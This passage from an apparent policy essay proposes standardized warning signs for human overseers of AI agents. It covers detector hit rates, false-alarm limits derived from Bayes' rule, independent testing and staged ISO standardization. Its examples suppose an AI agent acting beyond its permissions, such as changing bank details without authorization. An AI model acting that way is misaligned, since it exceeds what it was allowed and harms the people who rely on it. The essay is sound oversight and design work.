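| Pilot | Stop using the tool and follow the checklist | Seconds or minutes |
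| Driver | Take over the steering | Seconds |

An amber square that means "when you have time" in an office could be dangerous in a car. Pilots and nurses already have colour codes, which a universal AI sign would have to follow or disrupt. Research on content labels gives some support to the sector approach. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme that advised the drafters of the EU code, suggested that no single label suits audio, text and video. Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026) add in *Understanding AI transparency* that a generic "AI-generated" label often leads people to assume that AI wrote everything, even when it only edited a person's work.

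The best arrangement is probably a shared symbol for each state, with colour, urgency and instructions left to each sector. The state "unlike the tested inputs" means the same thing in a hospital and in a claims office, even though the next step differs. The EU code similarly fixes the letters "AI" as the main visual element and lets industries write their own good practices, provided these agree with the code and are public.

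Nobody appears to have tested whether people who learn an AI warning on one system recognize it on another. Researchers could train one group of claims officers with the symbols and another with text warnings only, then move both to a fraud-screening system that shows the same symbols in different colours. If the symbol-trained group did not take the right action more often than the other group in the first days on the new system, the case for a universal set of symbols would be much weaker.

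### Standardizing too early or too late

A standard written now could entrench a bad design. No symbol for the three states has passed a comprehension test, and the detectors for those states are improving quickly. At an event held by CCIA, a technology industry association, speakers warned that the EU code could lead to "labelling fatigue" and to technical requirements that would soon be out of date (CCIA, 2025). CCIA's members would have to follow the code, so they have an interest in lighter rules, but the concern is reasonable. Browser makers took years to retire the lock icon after people had learned the wrong meaning for it.

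Waiting is also risky, because companies will invent their own signs in the meantime, and these may spread before anyone has agreed on what they mean, as the sparkle icon did. Once overseers have learned a dozen company symbols, a standard sign will have to compete with them.

The standard could be published in stages. SC 42 could first define the three states and the detector tests, which are useful whatever the sign looks like. Meanwhile, companies could use agreed plain-text headings, such as "Stop this payment". ISO could add the drawings once they have passed testing, at first in a technical specification, which it uses for subjects that are still developing. The numbers for detector performance should be in a separate part that the committee can update often, because ISO's ordinary five-year limit for reviews would be far too slow for detectors. By comparison, the AI Office plans to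 review the EU code, which it oversees, at least every two years.

The wording also needs a legal check. PPC Land reports that the law firm Bird & Bird suggested the EU code may have made the word "generated" optional because it could imply that a work has no human author and therefore no copyright. A warning such as "The agent changed the bank details without permission" could likewise become evidence against a supplier. Suppliers may push for vaguer wording, which the committee should reject if overseers understand it less well.

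### What to fix besides the drawing

If a standard specified only the drawing, any supplier could put a trusted symbol on a poor detector. The table lists other proposed requirements for the standard, with the "outside the mandate" sign as the example. Its figures are starting points for discussion.

| Part | What the standard should state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which events must produce the sign, and which must not | The agent takes an action that its written permissions do not allow, even a harmless one |
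| Minimum detector performance | The lowest acceptable hit rate and predictive value | The detector catches 70% of staged oversteps, and at least 15% of warnings are true |
| Required action | What the overseer does first, and what the system does meanwhile | The payment stays on hold until the overseer has opened the bank record |
| Detector failure | What appears when the detector stops | "Checks are not running" |
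| Transfer | Whether the warning follows the case into other systems | The appeals office sees the warning and how the overseer resolved it |
| Retesting | Which changes require a new test | A new model, a new detector, a new drawing or a new group of overseers |

The standard should not set one false-alarm rate for everybody, because predictive value depends on how common oversteps are. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives the highest false-alarm rate that still meets a target predictive value v:

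f = hb(1 − v) / [v(1 − b)],

where h is the hit rate and b is the base rate. With h = 70% and v = 15%, the limit is 0.4% in the claims office, where one action in 1,000 is unauthorized. It would be 4% in an office where the figure is one in 100, and 0.04% where it is one in 10,000. The supplier should therefore publish the hit rate and false-alarm rate, and each office should work out the predictive value from its own base rate.

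Suppliers should not choose the test cases themselves, since they could pick easy ones. An independent laboratory could stage 100 oversteps that the supplier has never seen. The detector would have to catch at least 79 of them for the whole 95% interval to lie above 70%. The laboratory would need new cases for each round, since otherwise suppliers could tune their detectors to the old ones.

A supplier whose detector fails should not be allowed to use the standard symbol. This protects the symbol's reputation, but it could leave overseers of the weakest systems without a warning they recognize. The supplier could still show a plain text warning and the detector's measured hit rate, so that the overseer knows to check some unmarked actions too.

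Retesting can be limited to what has changed. A new model may make different mistakes, so the laboratory has to test the detector again, but overseers still know what the octagon means. If the drawing changes, only comprehension needs retesting. When a company introduces the sign to another profession, it has to test comprehension with those people and estimate the base rate again, because their AI system may exceed its mandate much more or less often.
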